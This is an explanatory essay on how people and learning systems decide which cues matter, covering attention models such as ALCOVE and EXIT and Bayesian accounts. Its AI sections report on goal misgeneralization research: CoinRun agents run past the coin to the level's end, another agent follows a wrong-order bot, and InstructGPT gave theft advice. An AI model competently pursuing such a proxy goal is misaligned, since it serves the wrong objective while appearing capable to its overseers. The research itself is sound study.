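# How people learn which features matter, and whether AI systems can learn goals the same way

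## Why examples alone do not show which feature matters

Learning from examples means working out which features of a situation predict an outcome. Examples are often not enough to show this, because several features appear together every time. Suppose a learner sees several red balls, each of which brings a reward. These examples fit the rule "red things bring rewards", but they also fit "round things bring rewards" and "things that are both red and round bring rewards". People usually settle on one such rule after a few examples, and cognitive scientists disagree about how they do it. Researchers in artificial intelligence face the same problem with neural networks, programs that learn by adjusting large numbers of internal connections, because a network that learns the wrong rule can do well in training and fail afterwards.

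Colour and shape are *stimulus dimensions*, properties on which stimuli vary. "Red" and "round" are *cues*, values on those dimensions that a learner can use to predict the reward. Suppose roundness earns the reward in the situations where the learner will later act. Red is then a *spurious cue*, one that predicts the reward in training but not in those later situations. If colour determined the reward there instead, "round" would be the spurious cue, but the training examples would look the same.

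Seeing more rewarded red balls or unrewarded blue cubes does not help a learner choose among the three rules, because all three predict a reward for every red ball and none for any blue cube.

| Rule | Red ball | Blue cube | Red cube | Blue ball |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Red" | reward | nothing | reward | nothing |
| "Round" | reward | nothing | nothing | reward |
| "Red and round" | reward | nothing | nothing | nothing |

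Only red cubes and blue balls are *distinguishing cases*, situations where the candidate rules lead to different behaviour. One such case may not be enough. If a red cube brings a reward, only "red" fits, but if it brings nothing, two rules still fit, and the learner needs a blue ball to choose between them.

A learner that has seen no distinguishing case but still picks a rule must get that preference from something other than the examples. *Inductive bias* is whatever makes a learner prefer one generalization over others that fit its examples equally well. It might be a habit of looking at shape first, a preference for short rules, or an assumption about how someone chose the examples. In a neural network, it includes the network's design and training procedure. A learner with no inductive bias could list the rules that fit, but would have no grounds for any prediction about a red cube.

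Many theories describe a learner's leaning towards some features with *attention weights*, numbers for how much each dimension or cue counts in judgements of similarity or in predictions. *Focused and distributed* (Castro, Albrecht-Buehler and Wasserman, 2026) uses one such theory, Robert Nosofsky's Generalized Context Model, to analyse how pigeons sort pictures. In that model, a learner compares a new object with remembered ones. The distance *d* between two objects is the sum of their differences on each dimension, each multiplied by its attention weight. Their similarity is e^(−cd), where *c* is how finely the learner discriminates overall. Suppose *c* is 3, and red differs from blue, and ball from cube, by 1. With a weight of 0.9 on colour and 0.1 on shape, a red cube has a similarity of 0.74 to a remembered red ball, and a blue ball has only 0.07. Swapping the weights swaps these figures.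 With equal weights, both similarities are 0.22, so neither object seems much like a red ball, and the learner comes close to following the rule "red and round".

The same ambiguity affects a program that has to learn what somebody wants. In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) give an example that involves no neural network. An assistant learns to book flights from two of Alice's past choices. It scores each flight by a weighted sum of its cost, its number of stops and whether it flies at night, and looks for weights that rank Alice's choices first. Both times, Alice chose the only non-stop flight, and it flew at night. Her true weights are −1 for cost, −5 for each stop and −3 for flying at night. These reproduce both choices, but so do +1, −5 and +2, which favor expensive night flights. An assistant that learns the second set can book the flight Alice would like least.

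### Setting the cues against each other

Attention cannot be seen directly, as Castro and colleagues point out, so researchers infer it from behaviour. Their basic tool is the *cue-conflict test*, in which cues that agreed during training point to different answers. The experimenter trains the learner until it responds reliably, then offers, say, a red cube and a blue ball, and records the choice. *Redundant Relevant Cues* describes a similar test for people. The training items fit two rules, that the category consists of yellow balloons or that it consists of stretched balloons, and people's classifications of new items show which rule they learned. One group learns the category with the name "alpha" and the other with the name "inflate". The expectation was that "inflate" would draw people to the stretching, while the "alpha" group would vary. The examples favour neither rule, so any such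 difference would have to come from what people already know about balloons.

Someone who learned "red and round" expects nothing from either a red cube or a blue ball, so when choosing between them they may pick at random, just as someone with no rule would. Good designs therefore also show one cue without the other. Castro and colleagues trained six pigeons on patterns of five coloured circles. One circle always identified the category, while the other four were right most of the time. Some test patterns set the reliable circle against most of the others, some showed it alone, and some left it out. The birds got food on every test trial whatever they chose, so the test could not teach them an answer. In an earlier experiment with seven features, the same laboratory had found that pigeons spread their attention over several of them, although one would have been enough.

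For networks that name the object in a picture, the usual version of the test combines the shape of one class with the surface texture of another. The standard score, shape bias, is the number of answers that match the shape divided by the number that match either cue. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, found serious faults in the widely used set of 1,280 such images. In a picture of a keyboard with an elephant's texture, for example, the texture obscures the keyboard. When 88 people tried to identify the cues, their agreement was 0.73 for shapes but only 0.29 for textures, where 1 is perfect agreement. The score also hides how often a network identifies each cue correctly. A network that gets 8% of shapes and 2% of textures right scores the same as one that gets 80% and 20%. *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* (2025) adds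 that the "texture" in these images includes colour and pieces of outline, so an answer that matches the texture may rest on those instead. These faults are in the pictures and the scoring, so the method can still show which cue a learner uses if both cues are recognisable and the tester reports the use of each separately.

### The coin at the end of the level

The red-ball problem occurs in programs that act as well as in programs that classify. In reinforcement learning, a program called the agent takes actions and receives a numerical reward, and an algorithm makes the actions that led to high reward more likely. *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) introduced CoinRun, a video game for studying such agents. A character starts at the far left of a level, has to get past fixed and moving obstacles that kill on contact, and collects a single coin at the far right.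 The coin is the only source of reward. A computer generates the levels, so an agent can practise on a great many and cannot succeed by memorising a few.

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents on 100,000 of these levels for 200 million time steps. The coin paid 10 and always lay against the wall at the right-hand end, so "get the coin" and "get to the right-hand end" earned exactly the same. Then the researchers moved the coin to random places that the agent could reach. The agent still dodged monsters and cleared obstacles, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. (When even a small share of the training levels had the coin elsewhere, this happened far less.)

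An agent that runs to the right will hit some coins by accident, so a count of coins means little without a comparison. In *CoinRun*, Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) repeated the experiment with their own scoring. The trained agent got the coin in 59.13% of 50,000 test levels. A crude program that picked at random among three rightward moves got it in 55.50%, and Armstrong and colleagues think the gap may only reflect the trained agent's skill at staying alive. Shah and colleagues made the coin invisible in their own replication, and the agent's reward hardly changed. The coin may still have influenced the agent slightly, because in the original experiment the agent missed it somewhat less often than a policy that ignored it would have.

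"Run right" and "run to the wall" had also coincided in training, so Langosco and colleagues separated them with a wall that the agent could pass through. The agent reached the wall in 114 cases, and each time it went through and kept going right. The agent's network also includes a critic, which estimates future reward. Its estimate peaked just before the wall, and whether a coin was in view made no discernible difference. The critic and the part of the network that chooses actions had therefore learned different substitutes for the coin, although both were trained on the same reward. *Empirical Observations of Objective Robustness Failures* (jbkjr and Langosco, 2021), an earlier write-up of the project, suggests that the agent learned "run right" because it is such a simple pattern of action. Agents can also learn to follow cues other than position. In a related maze, they usually followed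 colour over shape.

"Reach the end" is a *proxy goal*, a goal that earned reward in training only because it coincided with the intended goal. A level with the coin in the middle is a distinguishing case, because the two goals require different behaviour there. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) points out that an agent can still learn a proxy goal when training includes distinguishing cases, as long as they are rare, because an agent with the wrong goal then loses almost no reward.

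### Goal misgeneralization

*Goal misgeneralization* occurs when an agent trained with a correct reward competently pursues a proxy goal in new situations. Formally, R is the reward that the designers intended and R′ is some other reward. The agent's behaviour is consistent with maximising either reward in the training environments, but only with maximising R′ in the new ones.

In this failure the agent remains competent, which distinguishes it from a plain loss of ability. Shah and colleagues show both failures in one agent, trained to visit coloured spheres in the right order in a three-dimensional world where an expert bot often led the way. When they turned the agent's view upside down, it got stuck and did nothing coherent. When they replaced the expert with a bot that visited the spheres in a wrong order, the agent followed it competently, collected penalties, and did far worse than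 random movement would have, even though its inputs included its past rewards. Langosco and colleagues make the distinction exact by comparing how probable an agent's path is if it is heading for some goal with how probable the path is if the agent is following a fixed table of reactions. In a small grid world, their method gave a probability of 0.9999 that a path to the goal's former location was goal-directed, and 0.07 for the path of a policy that had lost its way. The calculation quickly becomes unworkable in larger worlds.

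The same remedy can also reduce one of the two failures and worsen the other. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) considers an agent that plans with a learned model of how the world works. A better model should prevent some incompetent behavior, but if the agent has learned a skewed sense of what is rewarding, it will also carry out the wrong plan more effectively.

A badly written reward is a different fault. The designers reward the wrong thing, so the agent scores well by doing something they dislike, whereas the CoinRun agent scores badly on the reward that trained it. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) notes that both faults can occur together, and outside games they can be hard to tell apart. For example, Shah and colleagues discuss InstructGPT, a language model trained on human ratings, which gave detailed advice on stealing from a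 grocery store. They leave open which fault was responsible. The training may have contained few harmful questions, so that "be informative" and "be informative when it is harmless" called for the same answers. Or the raters, whose instructions put helpfulness first, might have preferred the harmful answer, in which case the feedback itself was at fault.

"Goal" here describes behaviour and doesn't imply desire. Describing agents as having goals is of some use in predicting what they will do. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained 108 agents to reach particular coloured shapes in mazes and then offered them pairs of objects. In about 90% of the pairs held back for checking, a single score per object correctly predicted which object an agent would choose more often. It is much less clear how often goal misgeneralization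 arises in ordinary use, because researchers designed many of the known examples, including CoinRun, to produce it.

### Where the views part

The red-ball learner and the CoinRun agent both needed something besides their examples to tell which feature mattered, and the first dispute is about what that something is in people. One view is that people shift their attention towards whatever reduces their prediction error, the difference between the outcome they expected and the one that occurred. Another is that they treat "red", "round" and "red and round" as hypotheses and weigh how probable each one is. A third is that they rely mostly on preferences they held before seeing any examples.

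For each account, we also need to know whether the process steers people away from spurious cues or only lets them decide quickly. Someone who settles on "red" after three balls and then never picks up anything blue will not find out about the blue balls. For machines, we need to know whether training or design can give a network the human process. We also need to know whether that process would govern an agent's goals as well as the labels it gives pictures, since a network could sort objects just as people do and still run past the coin.

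## The view that people learn attention from their errors

Many psychologists hold that people learn which features matter from their prediction errors. After each error, people shift their attention towards the cues that would have reduced it, and they keep part of this shift for the next object.

Nicholas Mackintosh, who studied learning in animals, proposed in 1975 that each cue has its own level of attention, which rises when the cue predicts the outcome well and falls when it predicts badly. Nosofsky's Generalized Context Model later included attention weights in its similarity formula, but it has no rule for changing them, so researchers have to estimate them afterwards from people's choices. John Kruschke added such a rule in two models, ALCOVE and EXIT.

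*Models of Attentional Learning* (Kruschke, 2009) gives two reasons why such a mechanism would be useful. People who ignore an irrelevant dimension can apply what they learn about one object to every object that differs from it only on that dimension. Ignoring a cue they already associate with another outcome also lets them learn something new without damaging what they knew before.

### How ALCOVE works

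ALCOVE is a small neural network whose parts, unlike those of most networks, each correspond to something in a psychological theory. In Kruschke's *ALCOVE*, the model represents an object by its value on each dimension and goes through four steps on every trial.

1. It compares the object with every example it has stored, using the Generalized Context Model's formula. In symbols, the similarity of example *j* is s_j = e^(−c · Σ α_i · |h_ji − x_i|), where x_i is the object's value on dimension *i*, h_ji is the example's value, and α_i is the dimension's attention weight.
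2. It predicts each outcome *k* by adding up these similarities, each multiplied by an outcome weight w_kj that says how strongly example *j* points to that outcome: o_k = Σ w_kj · s_j.
3. It turns the predictions into choices. The probability of choosing *k* is e^(φ · o_k) divided by the sum of the same expression for all outcomes, so a larger φ makes the choices more decisive.
4. It receives the right answer, and changes both the outcome weights and the attention weights to reduce the squared prediction error.

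The last step uses gradient descent, which changes each number a little in whichever direction reduces the error fastest. If t_k is 1 for the outcome that occurred and 0 for the others, the changes are

Δw_kj = λ_w · (t_k − o_k) · s_j

Δα_i = −λ_α · c · Σ_j Σ_k (t_k − o_k) · w_kj · s_j · |h_ji − x_i|

where the two λs are learning rates. The first formula strengthens the link between similar examples and an outcome that the model underpredicted. The second depends on the stored examples that differ from the current object on dimension *i*. If those examples point to the right outcome, the difference was getting in the way, and attention to the dimension falls. If they point to the wrong outcome, attention rises.

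Suppose that red objects bring a reward, blue objects do not, and shape is irrelevant. The model has stored a red ball, a red cube, a blue ball and a blue cube, and is now shown a red ball. Let *c* be 1, and let the two colours differ by 1 and the two shapes by 1. The table shows how similar the other three stored objects are to the red ball, first with equal attention to colour and shape, then with most of the attention on colour.

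| Stored object | Differs in | Colour 0.5, shape 0.5 | Colour 0.9, shape 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red cube | shape | 0.61 | 0.90 |
| Blue ball | colour | 0.61 | 0.41 |
| Blue cube | both | 0.37 | 0.37 |

After the change, the outcome weight for the red cube counts for more in the model's prediction for a red ball, and the outcome weight for the blue ball counts for less. If the outcome weights for "reward" are 0.5 for the red objects and −0.5 for the blue ones, the prediction for the red ball rises from 0.32 to 0.57. The correct value is 1, so the error falls from 0.68 to 0.43, although the outcome weights have not changed. The second formula shifts attention in this direction after a single trial. Starting from equal attention, it raises the weight on attention to colour by 0.33 times the learning rate and lowers the weight on attention to shape by 0.08 times that rate.

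The formula multiplies every change in attention by the outcome weights, so if these begin near zero, attention can change very little until the model has learned some associations. Kruschke found this in a simulation where most examples followed a simple rule but two exceptions appeared four times as often as the other examples. At first, the model did better on the frequent exceptions. After it had learned some associations, it shifted attention away from the irrelevant dimension and began to do better on the rule-following examples than on the exceptions.

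### Which categories people find easy

ALCOVE has one attention weight for each dimension, so it can learn to ignore a whole dimension but cannot give extra weight to a diagonal combination of two. It should therefore learn *filtration* tasks, where one dimension is enough, more easily than *condensation* tasks, where the learner has to combine two.

*Dimensional Attention Learning in Models of Human Categorization* (Kruschke, 1991) tested whether people also learn categories faster when only one feature matters. The pictures were rectangles of four heights, each with a vertical line inside at one of four positions, and only eight of the sixteen combinations appeared. Four groups of 40 people saw the same 64 pictures in the same order, but with different category labels. Two groups had filtration tasks, where one needed only the height and the other only the position of the line. The other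 two had condensation tasks, which needed both features. People learned the filtration tasks much faster. Similarity alone would not predict this, because members of the same category are, if anything, slightly more alike in the condensation tasks.

ALCOVE reproduced the difference, as well as a smaller one. People learned the position task faster than the height task because they saw a bigger gap between the two middle positions than between the two middle heights. A standard network trained by backpropagation, which also uses gradient descent on error, learned all four tasks at essentially the same pace. Its typical deviation from people's choices was 0.152, against 0.116 for ALCOVE. The units in a standard network can respond to a diagonal as easily as to height. Learning from error is therefore not enough to produce the human pattern. ALCOVE produces it because Kruschke built in separate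 dimensions, each with its own attention weight.

The best-known evidence comes from an experiment that Shepard, Hovland and Jenkins published in 1961. Three dimensions with two values each, such as colour, shape and size, give eight objects. There are six basically different ways to divide these into two categories of four. Shepard and his colleagues tested only six people, so Nosofsky, Gluck and colleagues repeated the experiment with 120 students in *Comparing modes of rule-based classification learning* (1994). Each student learned two of the six divisions, stopping on each after 32 correct trials in a row or 400 trials in total.

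| Type | What separates the categories | Average error rate |
|---|---|---|
| I | One dimension, such as colour | 1.0% |
| II | Two dimensions together: red balls and blue cubes against blue balls and red cubes | 3.2% |
| III, IV and V | One dimension with exceptions, so that all three dimensions matter | 6.1%, 6.5% and 7.5% |
| VI | All three dimensions equally, so that the rule amounts to a list of the objects | 14.3% |

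The students needed 44 trials on average for Type I, 85 for Type II, and between 122 and 134 for Types III, IV and V. The order matched the original results.

Type II is the important case because theories based only on similarity, or on learning about each cue separately, predicted that it would be harder than Types III, IV and V. In those three, at least one dimension gives the right answer most of the time, whereas in Type II neither colour, shape nor size predicts anything by itself. But size is irrelevant in Type II, so someone who stops attending to it has only four kinds of object to learn about instead of eight.

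ALCOVE accounted for 95.5% of the variance in the students' learning curves. When Nosofsky and colleagues switched off its attention learning, the figure fell to 85.3%, and the model wrongly predicted that Type II would be harder than Types III and IV. This is strong evidence for some form of learned attention, since nothing else in the model had changed. Three competing models averaged 86.3%. One of them also learned which dimensions to favour, but it fitted badly because it used every partly helpful feature and combination at once. Nosofsky and colleagues suggest that people naturally attend to a more limited set.

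### Transfer to a new rule

If people store what they learn about attention, it should affect what they find easy to learn later. Many experiments have found that after learning a rule about colour, people learn a new rule about colour more easily than a rule about shape. But the new rule usually came with new colours and shapes, so the novelty of the objects could have contributed to this result.

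Kruschke avoided this by keeping the objects and outcomes the same and changing only which objects went with which outcomes. People first learned a Type II structure, where two dimensions matter and the third is irrelevant. The task then changed, without announcement, to a rule about one dimension. For some people this was one of the two that had mattered, and for others it was the irrelevant one. Four of the eight objects changed category in both cases, and no single dimension had predicted the outcome during the first phase. People still learned the new rule much faster when it used a dimension that had mattered before.

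ALCOVE shows the same advantage. By the end of the first phase, its weight on the ignored dimension, say size, is low, so it treats large and small versions of an object as almost identical. To learn a rule about size, it first has to raise that weight again.

This experiment shows that people carry attention over from one task to the next, but it does not show that prediction error directed that attention. Any process that found the two relevant dimensions could have the same effect. *Modeling Attention during Dimensional Shifts with Counterfactual and Delayed Feedback* (Malloy, Seow and Gonzalez, 2025) simulated one alternative. Its models chose among options where one feature, such as red, brought a reward 75% of the time and the others 25%. Halfway through 100 trials, the rewarding feature changed, either to another colour or to a shape. One model used its stored trials to calculate how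 much information each dimension gave about the reward. With immediate feedback, only this model did worse straight after a change of dimension than after a change of colour, as people do. A model that adjusted attention from prediction errors did not show this difference, but its rule just moved each feature's weight towards the latest reward. ALCOVE's rule depends on whether more attention to a dimension would have reduced the error, so the simulation is only a weak test of Kruschke's version of the theory. The study also included no new data from people.

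### What EXIT adds

ALCOVE changes attention gradually and applies the same attention weights to every object. EXIT can shift attention rapidly, and differently for different objects. Its cues are either present or absent, such as a patient's symptoms. As soon as the right answer appears, EXIT shifts attention among the cues, then uses the shifted attention to change its outcome weights. It also stores part of the shift for future use. Because shifting and storing are separate steps, a large shift on one trial may have little effect on the next.

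Suppose a medical student who already associates fever with flu sees a patient with a fever and a rash who turns out to have measles. Because fever predicted the wrong disease, the student's attention shifts to the rash before any other learning happens. The student then forms a strong link between the rash and measles, while the link between fever and flu barely changes. EXIT stores the shift with the combination of symptoms, so fever gets little attention the next time it appears with a rash but keeps its attention when it appears with other symptoms. Kruschke uses this mechanism to explain two effects of the order in which people learn. In *blocking*, people learn little about a new cue because a cue they already learned predicts the outcome. In *highlighting*, a distinctive cue becomes strongly tied to the outcome learned later.

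Cues in EXIT also compete for attention. Each has a raw strength g_i, and the model computes the attention it gets as g_i / (Σ g_j^p)^(1/p), where the sum covers all the cues present. When *p* is 1, the attention on all cues adds up to 1, so one cue can gain only if another loses. Galdo, Weichart and colleagues (2022) point out in *The quest for simplicity in human learning* that when *p* is below 1, spreading attention across cues lowers the total. With *p* at 0.5, for example, two equally strong cues get only 0.25 each, while a single cue with all the attention would get 1.

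Kruschke reports a test of this competition. People learned which key to press for words such as "peek" and "toll", while other words on the screen were irrelevant. If cues compete, eye-catching distractors should slow learning about the useful words. As predicted, people found the task harder when the distractors were familiar words such as "boy" and "cat" than when they were obscure ones such as "nabob" and "witan".

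There is also good evidence that attention depends on the particular object. The two eye-tracking studies in *Extremely Selective Attention* (2009) found that people quickly learn to attend to different features for members of different categories. *As Within, so Without, as Above, so Below* (Weichart, Galdo and colleagues, 2022) describes a task of this kind in which one feature indicates which of two others is relevant. People learned to look at that feature first and then at the one it indicated, and they ignored the third. A model that gives each dimension one fixed attention weight cannot produce this pattern.

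EXIT can store a different allocation of attention for each combination of cues, but people in this task also choose the second feature to look at after seeing the first, before any feedback. EXIT's allocation depends on which cues are present, and people cannot know that here until they have looked. Weichart and colleagues therefore added a second process to a model related to ALCOVE. This process updates attention continuously within the trial, using memories of earlier objects and the features the person has already seen.

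### When two cues predict equally well

In the experiments with Types I and II, the examples eventually showed which dimensions mattered. Red balls and blue cubes alone cannot show a learner whether colour or shape matters, because the two always change together. ALCOVE's errors therefore provide no basis for weighting one cue over the other, and its formula changes attention to both by the same amount. If the two weights start equal, they stay equal however many examples follow, and if colour starts slightly ahead, it stays ahead by the same amount.

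When several dimensions are equally informative, models driven only by error would spread attention evenly, but people tend to rely on one, according to earlier work cited by Galdo and colleagues. To find out what the models lack, they fitted many variants to people's choices and eye movements in four experiments, and to choices alone in a fifth. The results consistently favoured two additions, a preference for attending to as few dimensions as possible and competition, in which attention to one dimension suppresses attention to the rest. Rapid shifts of attention may matter too. Kruschke reports that RASHNL, a successor to ALCOVE that includes them, produces large individual differences like those among people.

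With these additions, the theory can explain why someone settles on a single cue after a few red balls. But which cue they settle on depends on what caught their attention at the start, or on chance, because the prediction errors are the same for both cues. If the chosen cue is spurious, this kind of learning will not correct the choice until the cue leads to a wrong prediction.

### Where people look

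Eye tracking measures attention more directly than choices do, and it shows that people learn to look at what they need. In *Eyetracking and Selective Attention in Category Learning*, Rehder and Hoffman (2003) had 72 students learn Types I, II, IV or VI while a camera followed their gaze. Each dimension appeared as one of two symbols, such as a question mark or an exclamation mark, and the three symbols were far enough apart on the screen to show which one a student was looking at. By the end, 17 of the 18 students learning Type I looked only at the one relevant symbol, and 16 of the 18 learning Type II looked only at the two relevant ones. Successful learners of Types IV and VI looked at all three.

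The way students got there fits ALCOVE less well. Averaged over the group, the number of symbols they looked at fell gradually, as the model predicts. But most individuals changed suddenly. One student learning Type I usually looked at all three symbols for the first 21 trials, then looked only at the relevant one. The same student's errors stopped after trial 20, with no sign of gradual improvement before that. Fifteen of the 18 students followed roughly this pattern, and only one shifted attention gradually. The results also didn't fit a rival theory that people begin by testing rules about a single dimension, because most students looked at nearly everything at first.

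A sudden change is compatible with the rapid shifts in EXIT and RASHNL, but its timing is harder to explain. If errors drive attention, gaze should change more after a wrong answer than after a right one. McColeman, Barnes and colleagues (2014), in *Learning-Induced Changes in Attentional Allocation during Categorization*, tested this in ten experiments. For each trial, they calculated the share of time a person spent looking at each feature, and added up the changes in these shares from one trial to the next. They then compared the changes after errors with those after correct answers. In most cases they found no substantial connection between eye movements and errors. They also note that people's gaze keeps changing well after the mistakes stop.

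Supporters of the theory can partly answer this objection by noting that, in these models, even a right answer can leave some prediction error. If a model predicts an outcome with a strength of 0.7 and the outcome occurs, the remaining 0.3 can still shift attention. Gaze is also an imperfect measure, because people may look at a feature without giving it any weight. But a wrong answer should usually produce a larger prediction error than a right one, so at least some difference ought to appear.

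Some results connect errors with where people look. Dolguikh, Tracey and Blair (2021), in *The ubiquity of selective attention in the processing of feedback*, used six sets of eye-tracking data to examine what people looked at after the right answer appeared. People studied the object more after a mistake. They also looked selectively at the relevant features during feedback, and increasingly skipped the feedback as they learned. Models such as ALCOVE assume that the learner takes in the whole object along with the right answer, so they leave out a stage at which attention could affect what people remember. Remick, in *Learning to attend*, ran three further experiments and concluded that gaze does respond to errors, but because cues compete, not because people use their errors to learn where to look. Overall, the eye-tracking evidence therefore supports learned, selective attention much better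 than it supports ALCOVE's rule for changing attention.

### One attention weight for several outcomes

Dome (2026), in *Why Shared Attention Vectors Fail*, identifies a mathematical problem in models of this family, including EXIT and RASHNL. These models keep one attention weight for each cue and use it to predict every outcome. Each outcome's prediction error pushes the weight up or down, and the model adds these pushes together. A cue that helps predict one outcome but not the others can therefore lose attention.

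Suppose a cue has an attention weight of 0.4. The error for one outcome raises the weight by 0.3, and the errors for three other outcomes each lower it by 0.25. The net change is −0.45, which would take the weight below zero. These models don't allow negative attention, so the weight becomes 0. The cue then has no effect on the model's predictions for any outcome, even though it was informative about one of them.

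Dome shows that this can happen when a model adds up the errors for several outcomes, changes attention by gradient descent, and sets negative weights to zero, provided that most outcomes push a cue's weight in the same direction. A different problem arises when opposing pushes are about equally strong. They cancel, so the weight hardly changes even though each outcome calls for a large change.

Three simulations showed both failures. Each used three objects made from four features. Dome trained the outcome weights first, then let attention shift in ten small steps. In the simplest simulation, each object predicted one of three outcomes, and the shared attention weights of all four features fell to zero at every step size Dome tried. The weights also fell to zero with five outcomes. When objects shared some of their outcomes, the opposing pushes on two features cancelled.

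The remedy is to give each cue a separate attention weight for each outcome and adjust it using only that outcome's error. In the example above, the weight for the first outcome would rise from 0.4 to 0.7, and the other three would fall to 0.15. Dome's simplest simulation then had 12 weights instead of four, and eight of them stayed above zero.

The result is about models, and Dome does not test whether people keep separate attention for each outcome. EXIT has also matched people's choices in experiments with more than one outcome, so the collapse evidently does not make its predictions wrong in every such task. Separate weights also make one of Kruschke's findings harder to explain. He found that when people had learned to ignore a cue in a particular combination, they were slower to learn about it later, even though it now predicted outcomes they had never met before. In Dome's scheme,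 a new outcome would have its own untrained attention weights, so the scheme would need a further rule for passing attention from old outcomes to new ones to explain why people were slower.

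## The view that people infer relevance by weighing hypotheses

When colour and shape predict a reward equally well, prediction errors give a learner no reason to prefer one over the other. Other psychologists propose that people treat "red", "round" and "red and round" as hypotheses about what brings the reward, give each a probability, and update these probabilities as they see more examples. How much attention someone pays to colour then depends on how likely they think it is that colour matters.

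The method is Bayesian inference. Before any examples, each hypothesis *h* has a *prior* probability P(h). Its *likelihood*, P(X | h), is how probable the examples X would be if *h* were true. Bayes' rule combines the two into a *posterior* probability:

P(h | X) = P(X | h) · P(h) / Σ P(X | h′) · P(h′)

where the sum covers every hypothesis under consideration. To predict whether a new object will bring a reward, the learner adds up the posterior probabilities of the hypotheses that include it.

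John Anderson applied this approach to categories around 1990, in his Rational Model of Categorization, which groups objects into clusters. *Unifying Principles of Generalization* (Wu, Meder and Schulz, 2025) singles out a later model by Joshua Tenenbaum and Thomas Griffiths as especially influential. That model helped settle an old dispute over whether people generalize by rules or by similarity. Each of its hypotheses is a rule with a sharp boundary, but the average over many such rules falls off gradually, much as similarity does in the Generalized Context Model.

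### What three red balls are evidence for

Suppose objects come in four colours and four shapes, making 16 kinds. "Red" and "round" each cover four kinds, and "red and round" covers one. If examples are drawn at random from the objects that bring a reward, and the rule is "red", only a quarter of the examples should be round, so three round ones in a row would be unlikely. If the rule is "red and round", all of them will be round.

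The *size principle* makes this exact. If a hypothesis covers *m* equally common kinds of object and all *n* examples fit it, the examples have likelihood (1/m)^n. Three red balls have likelihood (1/4)^3, or 1/64, under either "red" or "round", and 1 under "red and round". A learner with equal priors therefore favours "red and round" by 64 to 1 over either single cue. That hypothesis has a posterior probability of 0.97, and the learner gives a red cube a 1.5% chance of bringing a reward.

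On this account, examples are informative even when the learner already predicts them correctly. In ALCOVE, a tenth red ball changes very little if the model already predicts the reward, but under the size principle it multiplies the odds in favor of the narrower hypothesis by four again. However, the size principle does not discard the spurious cue. If the reward actually depends only on roundness, a learner who has settled on "red and round" will wrongly ignore blue balls.

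The calculation assumes *strong sampling*, in which someone draws the examples from the category itself. Under *weak sampling*, the learner comes across objects at random and then finds out which ones bring a reward. The true rule doesn't affect which objects turn up, so every hypothesis that fits the examples has the same likelihood. This holds for all three rules however many red balls the learner sees, so any preference among them comes from the prior.

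In *Sample size, number of categories and sampling assumptions*, Hendrickson, Perfors and colleagues (2019) tested whether extra examples make people more cautious about extending a category to new objects. In one experiment, 300 people saw either four or twelve examples of a single category and judged whether new objects belonged to it. The eight extra examples made people about 13% less likely to include a new object. This fits strong sampling and contradicts the Generalized Context Model, in which every added example makes new objects more similar to the category as a whole.

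When people saw examples of two categories, this narrowing disappeared. Another two-category experiment varied what people believed about the source of the examples. Those who thought all the examples were drawn at random extended the category with more examples to more new objects. Those who thought a helpful teacher had picked the eight extra examples answered almost exactly like people who had seen only four. Both groups saw the same objects with the same labels, so the difference is hard to explain by prediction errors alone. But even the teacher's examples did not produce the narrowing that strong sampling predicts.

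The objects in these experiments varied on only one dimension, so the results do not directly show how people choose between "red" and "red and round". They do suggest that the size principle has a weaker effect when a learner sees unrewarded blue cubes as well as rewarded red balls, because the learner then has examples of two categories. In that case, the choice would depend mostly on the prior.

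### What a preference for simple rules has to outweigh

Many Bayesian models give simpler rules a higher prior. *Holistic Reinforcement Learning*, by Radulescu, Niv and Ballard, reviews one group of models in which a rule's prior probability falls exponentially with its length. "Red" is shorter than "red and round", so this prior could explain why people often settle on a single cue. Under strong sampling, however, every red ball raises the odds of "red and round" over "red" by another factor of four, which the preference for the shorter rule has to outweigh.

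| Red balls seen | Odds from the examples for "red and round" over "red" | Probability of "red and round", equal priors | Probability of "red and round", each single cue favoured 100 to 1 beforehand |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 to 1 | 0.67 | 0.02 |
| 2 | 16 to 1 | 0.89 | 0.07 |
| 3 | 64 to 1 | 0.97 | 0.24 |
| 4 | 256 to 1 | 0.99 | 0.56 |
| 5 | 1,024 to 1 | 0.998 | 0.84 |

Four examples outweigh even a 100 to 1 preference for shorter rules, and five outweigh a preference of 1,000 to 1. With ten colours and ten shapes, three examples would cancel a preference of 1,000 to 1. Under weak sampling, the examples don't offset the preference, so even a slight one keeps its full effect.

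A learner cannot use simplicity to choose between "red" and "round", because they are equally simple. To choose, the learner needs a prior that weights colour and shape differently.

### Learning which dimensions to expect

People can acquire such priors from the categories they already know. Kemp, Perfors and Tenenbaum (2007), in *Learning overhypotheses with hierarchical Bayesian models*, explain this with an example from the philosopher Nelson Goodman. Someone empties several bags of marbles and finds that each contains only black marbles or only white ones. They draw one black marble from a new bag and conclude that the rest are black too. One marble would normally reveal little about a bag, but they have learned from the earlier bags that each bag holds marbles of one colour. This generalisation is an *overhypothesis*, abstract knowledge that shapes the more specific hypotheses a learner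 considers.

The model in this study learns about individual bags and about bags in general at the same time. For bags in general, it estimates β, the average proportion of black marbles, and α, which is low when each bag tends to be uniform. If the learner has drawn *n* marbles from a new bag and *k* were black, the probability that the next is black is

(αβ + k) / (α + n)

for given values of α and β. With β at 0.5, one black marble makes this probability 0.95 if α is 0.1, but only 0.55 if α is 10.

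The model has a separate α for each dimension, which allows it to choose between "red" and "round". Suppose the members of each earlier category shared a shape but came in many colours. The learner then has a low α for shape and a high one for colour, and expects the members of the next category to share a shape too. Kemp and colleagues use this mechanism to explain how children could learn to extend a new name to objects of the same shape.

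Adults make similar inferences. In a 1983 study by Richard Nisbett and his colleagues, people imagined meeting one member of an island tribe, the Barratos, who was brown-skinned and obese. They concluded that most Barratos were brown but gave a much lower estimate for obesity, often explaining that members of a tribe share a skin colour but differ in weight. Kemp and colleagues gave their model 20 invented tribes with this pattern. Given one brown member of a new tribe, the model predicted that 99% of the tribe would be brown, but it needed many more examples to predict that most members would be obese. A version that could not learn α and β predicted 75% for both. The simulation shows that this kind of experience would be enough to produce people's answers, though nobody knows what experience the participants had.

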